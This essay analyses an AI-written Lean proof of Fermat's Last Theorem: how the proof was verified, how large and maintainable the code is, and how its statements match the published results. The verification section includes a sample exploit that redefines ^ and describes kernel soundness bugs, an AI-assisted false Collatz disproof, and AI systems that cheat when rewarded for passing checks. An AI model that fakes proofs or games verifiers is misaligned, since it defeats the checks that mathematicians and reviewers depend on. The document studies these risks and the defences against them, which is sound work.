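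METR's November results support this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers, but it is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

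The gap can't be due to older models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, is newer than Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic compares with the one behind the August proof.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because they compare different kinds of tasks and Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. A gap of roughly that size would still make it unwise to predict performance in an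 office from performance on a benchmark or from a Lean proof.

Still, the Fermat project included open-ended work as well as verifiable work. The agents had to use judgement to choose a definition of a Jacobian or the next lemma to state, because no program could determine the right choice. They found out later whether they had chosen well, when a proof went through or got stuck. This makes the run better evidence about long projects than a collection of 30,000 exercises would be. The same success seems most likely in work where agents can test small steps easily and a bad plan soon leads to a step that fails. Writing software to a precise specification plausibly fits that description, unlike choosing a research direction.

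The code fits this pattern. The kernel confirmed that the proofs are valid, but it did not check whether anyone could read or reuse them. Two weeks later, Claude judged the result "not readable as mathematics". Nobody had told the agents to write for human readers, so this doesn't show that they couldn't. But a kernel can't check whether an explanation is clear, and the August run offers little evidence of how well a team of agents would do at a long job where clarity was the goal.

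## How the finished proof was checked

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on 17 August, Lean had accepted 29,511 proofs one at a time but had never processed them together. Anthropic's team combined them over the next two days and then tested the result with tools that other people had written to catch faulty or deceptive proofs.

### From separate cards to one project

Prove2Me compiles each proof against only the statements of the cards it relies on, so the platform held 29,511 checked implications. Together they prove the theorem only if every assumption is itself proved, no chain of assumptions is circular, and each agent proved exactly the statement that others had assumed. The platform's software tracked these conditions, and a bug in it could have marked a card as proved when part of the argument was missing.

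On the morning of 18 August, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform, as Claude had announced the night before. This kind of recheck catches wrong statuses in the platform's records, undeclared assumptions and circular arguments.

The check still relies on software outside Lean to match up thousands of separately compiled files, and the same words can mean different things in two Lean files. An agent ran into a harmless case of this on Day 9. Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` both for a function in complex analysis and for a family of matrix groups in the theory of modular forms. The agent's file had opened both parts of the library, so Lean reported an ambiguous term. If the file had opened only one of them, Lean would have used that meaning without a warning.

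On 19 August the team built the whole proof as a single Lean project. Each proof in the project uses the actual theorems it depends on instead of placeholders, so Lean checks every connection between them. Claude had expected the preparation for this build to take about a week.

The build fails if the final theorem depends on any axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. This check also catches a forgotten `sorry` anywhere in the proof or the lemmas it depends on, because Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom.

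### The right words with the wrong meaning

A project can pass all of these tests and still prove the wrong theorem. Buzzard's later Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false because it does not exclude zero.

A false statement at least can't have a proof. It is worse if a statement looks right, has a valid proof and means something else. Apart from the names of the variables, the theorem in the following made-up file has the same text as the final theorem in Claude's code, which Asher reproduces:

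```lean
import Mathlib

instance : HPow ℕ ℕ ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => 1⟩

theorem fermat_last_theorem
    (k : ℕ) (hk : 3 ≤ k)
    (x y z : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) :
    x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k := by
  show 1 + 1 ≠ 1
  decide
```

The line that starts with `instance` makes `^` between natural numbers always return 1. The "theorem" then means only that 1 + 1 is not 1. The proof uses no `sorry` and no suspicious axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

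Anthropic's build guards against this by deriving Mathlib's own `FermatLastTheorem` from Claude's theorem. Mathlib's authors fixed the meaning of that statement in their own files, and a later file cannot change what `^` means there. With the ordinary meaning of `^`, the derivation can be very short:

```lean
example : FermatLastTheorem :=
  fun n hn a b c ha hb hc =>
    fermat_last_theorem n hn a b c
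      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero ha) (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hb) (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hc)
```

Mathlib assumes that the three numbers are nonzero and Claude's theorem assumes they are positive, so the last line converts one assumption into the other. With the fake theorem, Lean would report a type mismatch.

### Why odd definitions further down do no harm

The final statement mentions only natural numbers, their order, addition and powers. Claude's own definitions, such as that of a modular curve, appear only inside the proof, and mistakes in them can't make the final theorem false. The argument has the form

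$$\text{solution} \;\Rightarrow\; M \;\Rightarrow\; \text{contradiction},$$

where $M$ is the claim that the Frey curve is modular.

Valid proofs of both arrows lead from a solution to a contradiction, whatever $M$ means. If Claude had accidentally defined "modular" so that every curve qualifies, the first arrow would take one line to prove. But $M$ would then be no help in proving the second arrow, which would be as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem from scratch. If no curve qualified, the second arrow would be trivial and the first would be as hard as the whole theorem.

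Unlike an axiom, a definition adds no assumption. But an odd definition can make an intermediate theorem weaker than its name suggests, which matters to anyone who wants to cite that theorem by itself.

### Comparator

Compiling a Lean file can run programs that the file contains. A malicious program could add a theorem to Lean's memory without sending it to the kernel, or alter compiled files on disk. A notice about Lean on a computer security mailing list mentions both routes (Openwall, 2026). An ordinary build is therefore a weak test of a proof whose author might cheat, and AI systems sometimes cheat when they are rewarded for passing a check.

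The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, wrote a tool called comparator for this situation. The user supplies a short reference file containing the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool then works as follows, according to its documentation, *Comparator*.

1. It builds the reference file and the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
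2. It exports both as plain data.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use.
4. It checks that the submitted proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel again.

Comparing the definitions would reveal the false meaning of `^` in the example above, and the replay would detect a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Anthropic ran comparator on the released files, with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof passed.

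A bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July 2026 shows why the replay is useful. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's 2026 release notes, the bug did not affect Comparator.

### A bogus proof in a few lines

On 9 September, Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that, because of a bug, appeared to check in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Claude's project had moved to Lean 4.33 by the end of August, so the bug might have affected the real proof as well.

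Claude's proof does not exploit a mismatch between a compiled function's result and the result its logical definition gives. Lean's kernel uses only the definition, so a proof that relied on the compiled result would have to add it as an extra axiom. Claude's proof has no extra axioms, and comparator would have rejected it if it had.

Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Part of the bug was a memory-safety problem, and a Lean developer proposed a fix for that part about 90 minutes after the report. The complete repair is in version 4.34.

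A second kernel would not have helped much against this trick, because kernels don't check whether an axiom is true. A second kernel is useful when the official kernel has a bug.

### The false disproof of Collatz

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the "disproof" to a bug in the official kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction.

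*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) is the developer's account of the bug, which concerned types whose definitions contain other types, such as a tree in which each node has a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one. If the inner type had a parameter that its definition never used, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel didn't check it. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it.

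Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug in how it extracted one component from a larger object, and the false proof used an expression that got past nanoda too. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

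Comparator gave no protection by itself, because it relies on the official kernel. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2, which fixed the bug, confirm this. Openwall quotes de Moura as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

The agents wrote the Fermat proof for Lean 4.30. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected by the kernel bug, so the kernel that accepted the cards during the run probably had it. Lean 4.33 contains the fix, according to its release notes. Anthropic ran comparator on the released files after the move to 4.33, so that check almost certainly used the repaired kernel.

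### What nanoda adds

Anthropic also ran nanoda on the released files, and it accepted every declaration. Because the proof is large, the team used small patches that make nanoda faster and, according to Anthropic, do not change its typing rules. A speed patch can still introduce a mistake, for example by reusing a stored result where it doesn't apply. Anthropic published the patches, so others can check them.

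A false step would survive only if both kernels accepted it. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that such double-checking is worth much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, nanoda had also failed. Paulson prefers an older design, due to Robin Milner, in which the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems. The system then doesn't need to store complete proofs, which take up a lot of memory.

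De Moura's evidence from the following days partly answers this. An OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity AI to search the official kernel for more bugs. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is compatible with Paulson's remark, which was about false proofs that had already got past a kernel, not bugs found by deliberate searching. But a second kernel that catches most known bugs in the first is worth running on a proof that an AI wrote. Stored proofs also let outsiders recheck the result without trusting the process that produced it.

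All the kernel bugs in de Moura's account can be exploited only by a file containing a program that builds an unusual definition and passes it directly to the kernel. Ordinary definitions and proofs first go through other parts of Lean, which reject the bad expression. An agent trying to prove a lemma would be very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident.

### Checks by people outside Anthropic

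Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. He first put it in a sandbox on his own machine, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but the machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where he compiled the code and ran comparator. He wrote on Xena that "it checks out".

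Buzzard also looked for cheating, according to The Next Web. He had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, where an exploit would most likely be. It found about 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic, and Buzzard inspected them. He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problem in the version that the proof uses. He considers it extremely unlikely that Claude completed the proof with a hack, and notes that the code clearly develops the mathematics it needs.

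That last point is weaker than it sounds, because an agent stuck on one card could have faked only that card and left the rest of the code looking as it does now. The search for suspicious lines is better evidence, although an agent did the searching and Lean allows small programs inside proofs. The strongest evidence against a hidden hack is that two kernels accepted the proof.

Asher, who has no stated tie to Anthropic either, took the repository's own verification as given and examined the statements of the intermediate theorems. Trail of Bits studied Lean, not Claude's code. Buzzard therefore did the best-documented outside check of the complete proof, on a machine that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also reported the nanoda result. There is no particular reason to suspect either run, but repeating both on hardware that Anthropic doesn't control would be a simple way to settle any doubt.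 The files are public, and the main obstacle is the size of the computer required.

Newer tools would make such a test stronger. Since October, Lean has included four additional kernels and a single command that rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a certain version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so relying on it is somewhat circular. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so it should be able to check the Fermat proof.

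Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, now compares many more kernels, written in languages from Haskell to x86 assembly. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one has a bug, so the comparison can reveal faults that neither kernel's developers would have found alone.

### What one still has to trust

Nobody has to trust Claude, Prove2Me or the tactics in the proof files. What remains is a short list.

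- The final statement has to be faithful, which is easy to check for a theorem this elementary.
- Lean's logic has to be consistent. Mario Carneiro built a model of it in set theory, so a contradiction in Lean's rules would also be a contradiction in that set theory. Mathematicians can't prove outright that the set theory is consistent, but they already rely on theories of this kind.
- At least one of the two kernels has to be right about this proof. A bug in one is harmless if the other would have caught the error.
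- The compilers, operating systems and processors have to run the checkers correctly. The official kernel is a C++ program and nanoda a Rust program, so one compiler bug is unlikely to mislead both. Comparator is written in Lean, however, and the Trail of Bits bug shows that compiled Lean code can differ from its definition. A random hardware error would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and it is very unlikely that this happened in both Anthropic's run and Buzzard's.

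For most formalized results, the statement deserves more suspicion than the kernels. After Buzzard published a list of questions to ask about any Lean proof, the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages, which no kernel checks, claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one website.

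There is unusually little risk that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on a wrong definition. Buzzard contrasts theorems like it with the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized and whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. The meaning of that theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

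## The size, structure and upkeep of the code

Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so code can pass every check and still be hard to read, run or change. Most of the figures on these qualities of the Fermat code come from Claude's own assessment, made about two weeks after the run. Anthropic quotes the assessment in its timeline and doesn't say whether anyone checked the counts. Where outsiders measured the same things, they got similar results. Most of the figures are also unflattering, so Claude probably wasn't making the project look better than it is.

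### From cards to files

Claude counted 60,474 files in the project. The Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 the day after the announcement, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib.

The project has about twice as many files as theorems because each card became two files, one for the statement and one for the proof. The 29,511 theorems therefore account for 59,022 files, and the other 1,450 or so presumably hold definitions and other shared material.

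A proof file usually contains many proofs. An agent working on a card first proved small lemmas and then combined them, and the lemmas stayed in that card's file. There are about 533,000 of these lemmas, or an average of 18 per card.

The median file has 63 lines, according to Ullrich, compared with 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich thinks this is probably because the project separates statements from proofs. The median is a poor guide to the length of the proofs because nearly half of the files contain only a statement, so the median file is probably either a long statement or a short proof. The average file has about 220 lines. If every statement file had 63 lines, the other files would average about 375. Over 900 files have more than 1,500 lines.

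### What the generated preambles do

About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate. In Claude's assessment, which measures the generated text in bytes instead, preambles make up 31% of the code. The two figures are compatible if a typical preamble line is nearly twice as long as other lines.

A preamble is a block at the top of a file that switches off instances and simp lemmas that Lean would otherwise use automatically. An instance records that a type has a certain structure. For example, Mathlib has an instance recording that the integers form a ring, so any theorem about rings applies to them without further instructions. Simp lemmas are equations, such as `x + 0 = x`, that the tactic `simp` uses to simplify expressions.

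Instances and simp lemmas arrive with a file's imports, so a proof can break because of a file that its author never opened. Suppose a proof calls `simp`, which leaves the goal `n * (n + 1) = 6`, and the next line replaces `n * (n + 1)` with something else. If a new import contains a simp lemma that turns `n * (n + 1)` into `n ^ 2 + n`, then `simp` will leave `n ^ 2 + n = 6`, and the next line will fail because it has nothing to replace. One line in a preamble prevents this (the lemma's name is made up):

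```lean
attribute [-simp] mul_succ_eq_sq_add
```

During the run, each proof only had to compile with its own imports. In the single project that the team built afterwards, the theorems a proof uses may also bring in instances and simp lemmas. According to Claude, the preambles keep each proof's environment from changing.

This was a quick way to assemble 29,511 proofs written separately. But two files can treat the same expression differently, so a proof may fail when someone moves its lemma to another file. Mathlib's contributors share one set of instances and simp lemmas, and anyone who adds one has to repair any proofs it breaks.

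### Repetition

By Claude's count, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. Copied declarations (theorems, definitions and so on) take up about a fifth of the lines in these files. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

At 40%, more than 200,000 of the 533,000 local lemmas are repeats. The copied lines, a fifth of the total, probably number between 2 and 2.7 million, about as much text as all of Mathlib. The share of copied lines may be lower than the share of repeated statements because the repeated lemmas tend to be short. Agents may also have proved the same statement in different ways, so that only the statement counts as a copy.

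Word-for-word matching misses a lemma that two agents stated with different variable names or with the assumptions in a different order. It can also count two statements as the same when their words have different meanings in the two files. The first error is probably much more common, so the true amount of repetition is likely to be higher than Claude's figures.

The agents could search only for cards, not for these lemmas. Writing a new proof of a lemma a few lines long was probably quicker than looking for an old one anyway.

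### What "five times the size of Mathlib" means

The announcement by Anthropic describes the proof as over five times the size of Mathlib. As a count of lines, this is correct. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, measured Mathlib at 2.358 million lines and 254,173 declarations. The ratio depends heavily on what one includes:

| Fermat code | Lines | Multiple of Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 13.5 million | 5.7 |
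| without generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 4.5 |
| without boilerplate or verbatim copies | about 8 million (estimate) | about 3.4 |

Even the last row overstates how much mathematics the Fermat code contains, because the code uses more lines for each result. Without boilerplate, it has about 19 lines per theorem or lemma, while Mathlib has about 9 per declaration. The real gap is probably wider, since Mathlib's lines include its documentation and Anthropic published the Fermat code without comments.

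Measured crudely by lines per declaration, the Fermat code is typical of Lean written by AI. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries. Their totals give 17 to 21 lines per declaration for the AI-generated libraries, and 10 and 15 for the two other human-reviewed libraries. They left out the Fermat project because building and analysing it takes a lot of computation, so their more detailed findings may not all apply to it.

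One of those findings is that the AI-generated libraries proved more intermediate facts inside longer proofs, using Lean's `have` command. Other theorems can't use such a fact, so anyone who needs it has to prove it again. The AI-generated libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 of these per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-reviewed ones. Human authors also do this when they aren't writing for reuse, and Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 per theorem. The Fermat proof was also a one-off, so some of its length may come from its purpose rather than from having an AI author.

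The second Fermat run, in November, produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first, which makes it smaller than Mathlib. Its agents had a newer model and a head start, so not all of the difference was waste. But the shorter proof strongly suggests that 13 million lines overstates how much mathematics the theorem requires.

The code's size also doesn't measure how much mathematics it covers. Mathlib has material from most of undergraduate mathematics and a good deal beyond, whereas the Fermat code contains only what one proof needed. Projects of several million lines are also no longer rare. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes an initial development of about 3.2 million lines, and Tau Ceti, the largest library that Asher and Pellegrino studied, has 6.5 million.

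### A build of almost six hours

Building the project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 GiB of memory, according to Claude's assessment. Buzzard, who compiled it himself, wrote on Xena that it takes nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

Published build times for Mathlib suggest an even larger ratio. *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2* (Limperg, 2025) reported 11 minutes and 38 seconds on 96 cores, and *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reported 9 minutes and 30 seconds on a different processor. These times would make the Fermat build 30 to 37 times as long as Mathlib's. Buzzard's ratio is more reliable if he timed both builds on the same machine, as he seems to have done.

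The code has 5.7 times as many lines as Mathlib and takes 20 times as long to build, which is about three and a half times as long per line. Some of the proofs must take a lot of computation. Lean measures computation in units called heartbeats and stops processing a declaration that uses too many. The Fermat project's general limit is 20 times Lean's default, but about 11,700 files still set their own limits, up to 2,000 times the default, and some have no limit. Mathlib has five such settings, each for a single declaration. The number of files may also slow the build, because Lean has to reload the imports for every file.

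Few people have a machine this large. Limperg's Mathlib build took 2.6 times as long on 16 cores as on 96. The Fermat build would take about 15 hours on 16 cores if it slowed by the same factor, and about 35 hours if it slowed in proportion to the number of cores. Even on the large machine, Buzzard found Lean sluggish when jumping between files, and he preferred to browse the code on the web pages that Anthropic supplied.

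The project doesn't need a full build after every change, since Lean recompiles only the changed files and those that depend on them. Ullrich explains in his talk that in newer versions of Lean, files can opt into a module system in which proofs are always private, so Lean can avoid rebuilding other files when only a proof changes. Prove2Me got a similar benefit by putting statements and proofs in separate files. With the module system, a future project might get it without doubling the number of files.

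### Moving to a new version of Lean

Anyone who keeps a copy of Lean 4.30 and the matching Mathlib can keep checking the August version indefinitely. But people who want to combine the proof with new work, or benefit from fixes to Lean's kernel, need it to compile with current versions of Lean and Mathlib, which change constantly.

The team's move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%). Of these, 5,672 needed individual repair, or 19% of all proof files. At ten minutes per file, the repairs would take one person almost 24 working weeks.

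Anthropic doesn't say who made the repairs, but agents presumably did most of the work. The project was on Lean 4.33 by the end of August, so the repairs took two weeks at most. The software company Tweag (2026) calls maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs and finds language models rather effective at it. Tweag's experience is with proofs about programs, where a small change to a data type can break many proofs, but repairing a mathematical proof after a Mathlib update is much the same job.

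Upgrading the code by three versions of Lean required 5,672 repairs, or about 1,900 per version. By November, three of the libraries in Asher and Pellegrino's study used a pre-release of Lean 4.36, three versions later still. Some releases break far more than others, so one upgrade isn't enough to predict the next, but keeping the Fermat code current is likely to take thousands of repairs a year. The repetition adds to this work, because a change in Mathlib that breaks the lemma found in over 300 files could require over 300 repairs instead of one.

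The much smaller, human-led Imperial project was building on Lean 4.34 by 19 September, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. Reservoir also lists a number theory library, described there as maintained by Claude agents on four accounts. A coordinating agent writes tickets and updates the library to the latest Mathlib, which is supposed to happen every day. Other agents take the tickets and tidy proofs, split them up or make results more general. The Fermat code could be maintained in a similar way, but it would cost more, and someone would have to want it maintained.

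### Why Mathlib would not accept the code

The Fermat code breaks most of Mathlib's style rules. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, with two exceptions in the library. Its rules also call for a standard header on each file, lines of limited length, and an explanation of every definition and major theorem. The Fermat code has no explanations, and its lemmas have machine-generated names. Agents could fix most of this by splitting long files and writing descriptions, without understanding much of the mathematics.

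Making the theorems general enough for Mathlib is harder. Mathlib's maintainers want each theorem stated once, in its general form, so that people can use it for purposes its author didn't have in mind. Asher found that some of the Fermat project's intermediate results apply only to Frey curves. Generalizing such a result can require a different proof.

Even perfect code would have to wait for people to review it before it could join Mathlib. According to Claude's assessment, Mathlib had over 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026. Without boilerplate or copies, the formalization has roughly eight million lines, which would make 16,000 contributions of 500 lines each, about six times the existing queue. Mathlib's advice is that projects that need to move quickly use a separate repository, as Anthropic did.

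Mathlib also requires contributors to disclose their use of language models and to understand everything an AI wrote for them. Nobody could honestly submit the Fermat code under this rule today. A contributor would first have to work out what a given part does from files without comments, and might then prefer to write a cleaner version.

### What others could reuse

Claude suggests that people develop the missing parts of Mathlib, such as Néron models or the Jacobians of modular curves, and use the Fermat files as a worked reference. This seems sensible because the definitions in those files were sufficient to complete a very long proof. Contributors could see which properties the proof needed and avoid some false starts. Buzzard's team is already adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and he intends to continue.

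Using the code directly is less attractive, but possible. In the announcement, Buzzard says that the results of autoformalization are now "robust enough to be built upon", and points to the many layers of the proof. This is true within the project, where later theorems rest on thousands of earlier ones. The clearest case of reuse so far is that the November agents started with some of the August lemmas, but they were working for the same company on the same theorem. Someone with a different goal would have to deal with the preambles and the restricted theorems.

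Programs could probably make the code shorter. Asher and Pellegrino mention ProofOptimizer, which shortens generated proofs, and Proof-Refactor, which turns parts of long proofs into separate lemmas. Lean can confirm that each new version still proves the same statement, so an agent could try many changes with little risk. It could start with the verbatim copies, since replacing 300 copies of a lemma with one shared version needs no new mathematics, and Lean would usually report an error if two copies had different meanings. A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to follow, though, and no program can confirm that a person will understand it.

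Some readers have started from the explanations instead. In a Hacker News discussion opened by jlebar (2026), one commenter linked to a tutorial from `flt_for_human`, a set of tutorials on the proof. The linked tutorial explains how to tidy a supposed solution before introducing the Frey curve. The commenter thought such tutorials would be hard to produce without the formal proof as an outline, because AI agents have a lot of mathematical knowledge but are less reliable at working things out.

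## How the Lean statements compare with the published theorems

Anyone who wants to reuse part of the proof has to know what its intermediate theorems state. Anthropic and Claude refer to the main ones by the names of published results, such as Mazur's theorem or Ribet's theorem. But the Lean version of Ribet's theorem may be weaker than what Ribet proved, or slightly different, and the kernel doesn't compare Lean statements with papers. Such a difference wouldn't make the final theorem invalid.

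### Famous names, narrower theorems

According to Anthropic, Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs.

| Name | What the published theorem covers | What Claude's proof needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | the possible orders of rational points on every elliptic curve over the rationals | $\bar\rho_p$ is irreducible for the Frey curve |
| Langlands–Tunnell | two-dimensional complex representations with solvable image, over any number field | the Frey curve's $\bar\rho_3$, if irreducible, comes from a modular form |
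| Wiles | modularity of every semistable curve over the rationals | modularity of the Frey curve |
| Ribet | removing primes from the level of any suitable eigenform | taking the Frey curve's form down to level 2 |

In an update on the last night of the run, Claude mentions "the minimal R = T theorem" for modularity lifting. In the literature, the minimal case covers only lifts that behave no worse at each prime than $\bar\rho$ does, and Wiles needed a further argument to reach the general case. It is unclear from the update whether Claude used "minimal" in exactly this sense.

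Restricting a theorem can save a lot of work. Late on Day 4, for example, Claude examined a lemma and found a shortcut only for the Frey curve. The argument needed a bad prime whose exponent in the discriminant is not a multiple of $p$. For the Frey curve, the prime 2 works. For a general semistable curve, the proof Claude was looking at used Ribet's theorem. If every exponent were a multiple of $p$, level lowering would lead to an eigenform of level 1, and there are none.

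Dropping such a restriction can make a statement false. For example, if the first row of the table is shortened to "$\bar\rho_p$ is irreducible for large $p$", it is false for elliptic curves in general. Some elliptic curves over the rationals have a reducible $\bar\rho_{37}$, and some have a reducible $\bar\rho_{163}$. Mazur's 1978 paper shows that 163 is the largest prime for which this happens.

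### An audit by two AI agents

Asher published the most detailed comparison so far on 6 September, two days after the announcement. For each selected part of a paper, one AI agent compared the printed statements and constructions with the Lean code and reported where they agreed and differed. A second agent then checked the report against both the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for declarations the first agent had overlooked. In some of the published examples, the second agent corrected the first agent's report.

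Every comparison uses one fixed revision of the code and gives the number and page of the result in the paper. A reader who knows the subject can therefore check an individual comparison without trusting either agent.

The audit covers only selected passages, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the code departs from the literature. Both auditors were AI systems and may overlook the same things. Their failure to find a theorem is weaker evidence than their finding a difference, because the code contains over half a million lemmas with machine-generated names and no comments. A theorem they didn't find might be there under a name that nobody would think to search for.

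Some of the Lean statements Asher compared match the papers closely. Others apply only to Frey curves or define a term differently. Others present a construction only through a list of its properties, so identifying the corresponding object in the paper takes more reading. None of the differences Asher investigated established a mathematical error in the literature or in Lean. Two examples concern the word "modular".

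### Matching coefficients instead of a map

In the exposition that Claude followed, an elliptic curve $E$ with conductor $N$ is modular if there is a nonconstant map from the modular curve $X_0(N)$ to $E$, defined over the rationals. The exposition also gives two equivalent conditions in terms of isogenies, which are maps that respect addition and send only finitely many points to zero. One of them is that $E$ is isogenous to a geometric object built from a newform of level $N$. (A newform is an eigenform that doesn't come from a lower level.)

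Lean's coefficient-matching definition asks instead for an equation $W$ for $E$ with whole-number coefficients, a positive level $N$ and a weight-2 eigenform $f$ of that level such that

$$a_\ell(f) = \ell + 1 - \#W(\mathbb{F}_\ell)$$

for every prime $\ell$ that does not divide $N$ and at which $W$ is good. Here $a_\ell(f)$ is the coefficient of $q^\ell$ in $f$, and $\#W(\mathbb{F}_\ell)$ is the number of points modulo $\ell$.

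The curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2$, whose point counts match the eigenform of level 11, satisfies both definitions. The modular curve $X_0(11)$ is itself an elliptic curve, with the equation

$$y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2 - 10x - 20.$$

These are different curves, but a five-to-one isogeny maps $X_0(11)$ to the simpler one, so they have equally many points modulo every good prime. Modulo 7, for example, both have ten.

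If an isogeny exists, the counts agree. The converse, that equal counts imply an isogeny, is much harder to prove, and it is the theorem that would connect Lean's definition to the paper's.

1. Replace $f$ by a newform with the same coefficients at all but finitely many primes.
2. Use a construction of Goro Shimura's to turn the newform into an elliptic curve $A$, together with a map from a modular curve to $A$. The curves $A$ and $E$ have the same number of points modulo all but finitely many primes.
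3. Apply a theorem that Gerd Faltings proved in 1983: two elliptic curves over the rationals whose counts agree in this way are isogenous. Following the map to $A$ by the isogeny gives a map from the modular curve to $E$.
4. Show that the level of the newform is the conductor of $E$, which follows from work of Henri Carayol's.

Asher's agents did not find such a theorem in the code. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need it, because level lowering and the contradiction at level 2 can both be done from the coefficients. The Lean definition therefore looks like a sensible choice. The geometric definition would have required recovering a map from the coefficients, and formalizing Faltings's theorem would have been a major project of its own.

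There is a smaller catch for anyone who wants to apply the results. In its assessment, Claude says that modularity and semistability in the code are properties of "a chosen equation", and one curve has many equations. Replacing $x$ by $x/49$ and $y$ by $y/343$ in the simpler curve above and clearing fractions gives

$$y^2 + 343y = x^3 - 49x^2.$$

Modulo 7 this becomes $y^2 = x^3$, where all three roots of the cubic are equal. A semistability test based only on this equation would fail at 7, even though the curve has good reduction there. A user would first have to choose a better equation. The definition of modularity is less strict, because it requires only that some equation with whole-number coefficients works.

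### Congruences for Frey curves only

Ribet's step needs only a weaker kind of modularity, in which the eigenform matches the curve modulo $p$.

Here is an example with a curve that has nothing to do with Fermat's equation. The curve $y^2 + xy = x^3 + x^2 - 11x$ has conductor 33 and discriminant $3^6 \cdot 11^2$. The exponent of 3 is a multiple of 3, so Ribet's theorem for $p = 3$ removes the prime 3 from the level. The curve should then agree modulo 3 with the only eigenform of level 11, and it does:

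| Prime $\ell$ | $\ell + 1$ minus points on the curve | Coefficient at level 11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| 7 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | 4 | −6 |

The published definition requires the curve's mod $p$ representation to be isomorphic to one attached to an eigenform, meaning that a change of basis turns the matrices of one into those of the other. Lean's version, `ModularRepOfLevel`, requires only congruences like those in the table. Since an eigenform's coefficients need not be whole numbers, the Lean definition replaces "multiple of $p$" with "member of a maximal ideal that contains $p$ in the ring of all algebraic integers".

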